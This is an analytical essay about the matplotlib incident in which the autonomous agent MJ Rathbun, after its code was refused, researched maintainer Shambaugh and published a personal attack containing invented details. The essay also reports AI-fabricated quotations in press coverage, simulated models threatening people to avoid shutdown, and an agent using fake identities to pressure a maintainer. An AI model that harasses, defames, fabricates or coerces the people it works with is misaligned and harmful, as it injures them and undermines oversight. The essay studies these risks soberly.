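Matplotlib reserves some easy tasks for beginners. Shambaugh had found a way to make the library slightly faster. He took longer to write up the task and measure the gain than he would have taken to make the change himself, because he wanted a new programmer to learn from it.

MJ Rathbun, an AI agent, took the task instead. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI model a personality and leave it to act online with little supervision. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) describes the agent's first attempt. A script replaced one function in all 52 places where it appeared, and the project's automatic tests failed almost immediately because the replacement didn't work for every shape of data.

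Shambaugh closed the request because Matplotlib required a human who understood the changes to be involved in any new code, and he could see from the agent's website that it was an AI. He considered the refusal routine. The agent replied with a link to an article it had written about him, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted that week.

The article ran to about 1,100 words. The agent went through Shambaugh's own contributions, which included other speed improvements, and used them to call him a hypocrite. It also searched the internet for personal information and used it to argue that he was "better than this". It guessed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom", and it presented invented details as facts. A second article listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

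The agent later posted an apology but left the first article online and kept submitting code to other projects. Matplotlib's maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

### Was it the agent's idea?

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes and blog about its work. The operator usually answered its reports with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. When the agent reported the complaints about its article, the operator told it to act more professionally.

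The agent took its personality from a text file that it could edit. The file contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructions not to let anyone "bully or intimidate" it, but also not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because it contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator didn't know when an instruction not to stand down was added, so the agent may have written it.

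Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. The agent also produced its research and two long articles faster than a person could have. But the operator is anonymous, provided no private logs, and could have sent the agent instructions at any time.

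The 59 hours of activity are strong evidence that no person did all the work, but only weak evidence about whose idea the attack was, since one short message could have started it. Shambaugh's odds are careful guesses, and he could not check the operator's most important claim.

Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people think, because others could now use an agent for harassment even if this operator didn't. But it affects how other reviewers should judge their own risk. If the operator ordered the attack, the danger comes from people with a grudge, who could already have written such an article themselves. If the agent acted alone, refusing any agent's code carries some chance of an attack, even when nobody wishes the reviewer harm. That would be a new risk, though operators could reduce it by approving articles before their agents publish them.

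### The false quotations

Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack and attributed to Shambaugh several statements he had never made. Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made them up because his website blocks AI tools. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that the quotations came from AI. Its senior AI reporter apologised.

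The quotations weren't hostile. One was a warning that agents could research people and publish stories about them at scale, which is close to what Shambaugh believes. But the withdrawal led some readers to think that the story of the attack was itself unreliable. Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the text and explain exactly what had been wrong with it.

Shambaugh told Weiss in a 9 March interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that tracing the agent's operator would take a subpoena to GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, and then another to an email provider. He also said he didn't consider the article libellous, although his blog posts call it defamatory. The operator therefore faced little risk of legal action, which is one of the main dangers of attacking someone publicly.

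### Why it failed on Shambaugh

About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its article rather than to his account or the full discussion. He therefore called the article effective, although he had earlier called the attack on him "ineffectual". The article persuaded some strangers but didn't change his decision, so both descriptions can be right. The figure covers only comments he happened to read, so it doesn't measure public opinion.

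He was also unusually hard to frighten. He recognised that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't worry that an obsessive person might come to his home. He had already removed his personal details from commercial databases and frozen his credit reports, and he had time to spend hours that day drafting a reply. His expected loss, L, was therefore small, and he kept it small by answering quickly.

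Shambaugh told Weiss that he was "more excited" about volunteering than before, and that matplotlib's core developers were still meeting. His reasons were the people he works with, the project's value to science, and AI tools that speed up the work. None of these is a reaction to the attack, so his enthusiasm isn't clearly a backlash. He also said that people don't last long in a public role like his without a thick skin. If so, the reactions of reviewers who have stayed for years may not show how a newcomer would react.

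In his reply to the agent, he wrote that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off because he was curious to see how the situation developed. In the same reply, he defended the refusal and called the article wholly inappropriate. Someone who only counted bans would have recorded leniency towards an attacker, which could have looked like fear.

Shambaugh's belief that the attack "would be effective today against the right person" is plausible. A reviewer who mistook the agent for an angry human might fear a stalker, and this mistake will become easier to make as agents' writing becomes harder to recognise. Someone with an affair to hide would have more to lose than Shambaugh did.

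He also worried that a future employer's AI tools might find the article and report that he was prejudiced. He asked several chatbots to research his situation, but they often ended the conversation, which he attributed to their safety filters. Two of his readers thought Anthropic's model Claude had refused because people had filled the agent's pages with a piece of text that makes it stop responding. If they were right, those refusals are not evidence of how Claude would treat a job applicant.

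### Did other maintainers change what they did?

Other maintainers could easily have learned of the attack, since The Decoder and other outlets reported it. Many projects were also receiving code from agents, so their reviewers could readily picture themselves in Shambaugh's place. But the news was partly reassuring, because he kept his post and won a lot of public support, and the agent stopped posting on GitHub after he asked its operator to shut it down. A reviewer who had expected such an attack to ruin someone could reasonably have lowered her estimate of L.

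The clearest change is in Matplotlib's rules. In November 2025, its *Contributing guide* had rules against posting AI-written comments and required contributors to understand any code that AI helped them write, but it didn't mention agents. By 23 February 2026, Matplotlib had also banned posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. By June, it had barred outside agents from interacting directly with the project. Maintainers would also close any AI-generated pull request for a beginners' task, and the form for new pull requests included a question about whether contributors had used AI.

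The ban on agents may predate the attack, because the first two versions are about three months apart. In any case, Shambaugh was applying an existing policy when he closed the request.

The February wording of matplotlib's policy survives in a proposal by Matteo Golin that NuttX, another open-source project, copy it. Golin complained that NuttX, like many other projects, was having trouble with AI-generated requests, and one of the four links he gave was to the matplotlib dispute. He had first suggested hiding instructions in the project's templates to expose people who pasted them into a chatbot. One contributor thought the ban on agents was too strict, partly because people who aren't fluent in English might need AI to describe their work. Golin replied that the policy allowed that kind of help, but that a request created and submitted by a bot had no human involved. They were arguing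 about how to filter submissions, and neither mentioned a fear of being attacked.

Other projects have similar rules. silx's *Policy on generative AI* forbids fully autonomous requests and bars AI from easy tasks because a person should learn from doing them. *AI usage* (2026), from the Google Benchmark project, requires a human contributor to take responsibility for every change. A rule for the mapping library GDAL, quoted in *Tightening AI submission policy?*, bans submissions by agents and names OpenClaw.

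These bans are the opposite of what MJ Rathbun demanded in its article, which was for reviewers to judge code regardless of who or what wrote it. Frightened reviewers would be more likely to accept an agent's code or leave the request unanswered. But a strict rule can also protect a nervous reviewer, as a legal duty protects a frightened manager, so a ban doesn't prove that nobody was afraid.

Workload is the more likely reason for the rules. Matplotlib's guide says they are meant to protect its developers' limited time. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes "a tidal wave of AI-generated code" that the volunteers were already dealing with. The volunteers would have wanted to limit it even if every agent had been polite. A ban also does little to protect reviewers from attack, because someone still has to close each agent's request, usually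 under their own name, and must now refuse requests they might otherwise have accepted.

GitHub's public records would be a better test than the wording of the rules, because they show who closed each request and when. If the attack frightened reviewers, the records should show them refusing agents' requests more slowly after February, or leaving those requests to a few confident colleagues, while handling poor requests from people as before.

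### Blackmail and the cases nobody hears about

Before 2026, the best-known evidence that AI systems might coerce people came from simulations. As Shambaugh recounts, Anthropic ran tests in 2025 in which AI models resisted being shut down by threatening to reveal extramarital affairs, leaking secrets and taking actions that could kill. Anthropic considered the scenarios artificial and very unlikely to arise in practice. Because the tests were simulated, they couldn't show whether a real person would give in to such threats.

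MJ Rathbun's attack was less coercive than blackmail. A blackmailer holds something back, so the victim can prevent the harm by giving in. The agent published its article first and had no secret to reveal, so Shambaugh had little to gain by accepting the code. An agent that found something damaging and privately asked a reviewer to approve its code would have more leverage. If she agreed, other people might never learn that it had happened.

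In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer, who refused.

A few cases like these establish that agents can put pressure on real people. They can't show how often the pressure works, partly because someone who stands firm has more reason to talk about it than someone who gives in. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents attack ten maintainers and three of them give in. Each of the seven who refuse has a 60 per cent chance of going public, and each of the three who give in has a 10 per cent chance. We would expect to hear of about four refusals. If the three decide independently whether to speak, the chance that we hear from none of them is:

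0.9³ = 73 per cent

The public record would then probably contain only refusals, even though three in ten attacks had succeeded. A confidential survey of maintainers would be more likely to find the successful attacks than a search of blogs and news reports would.
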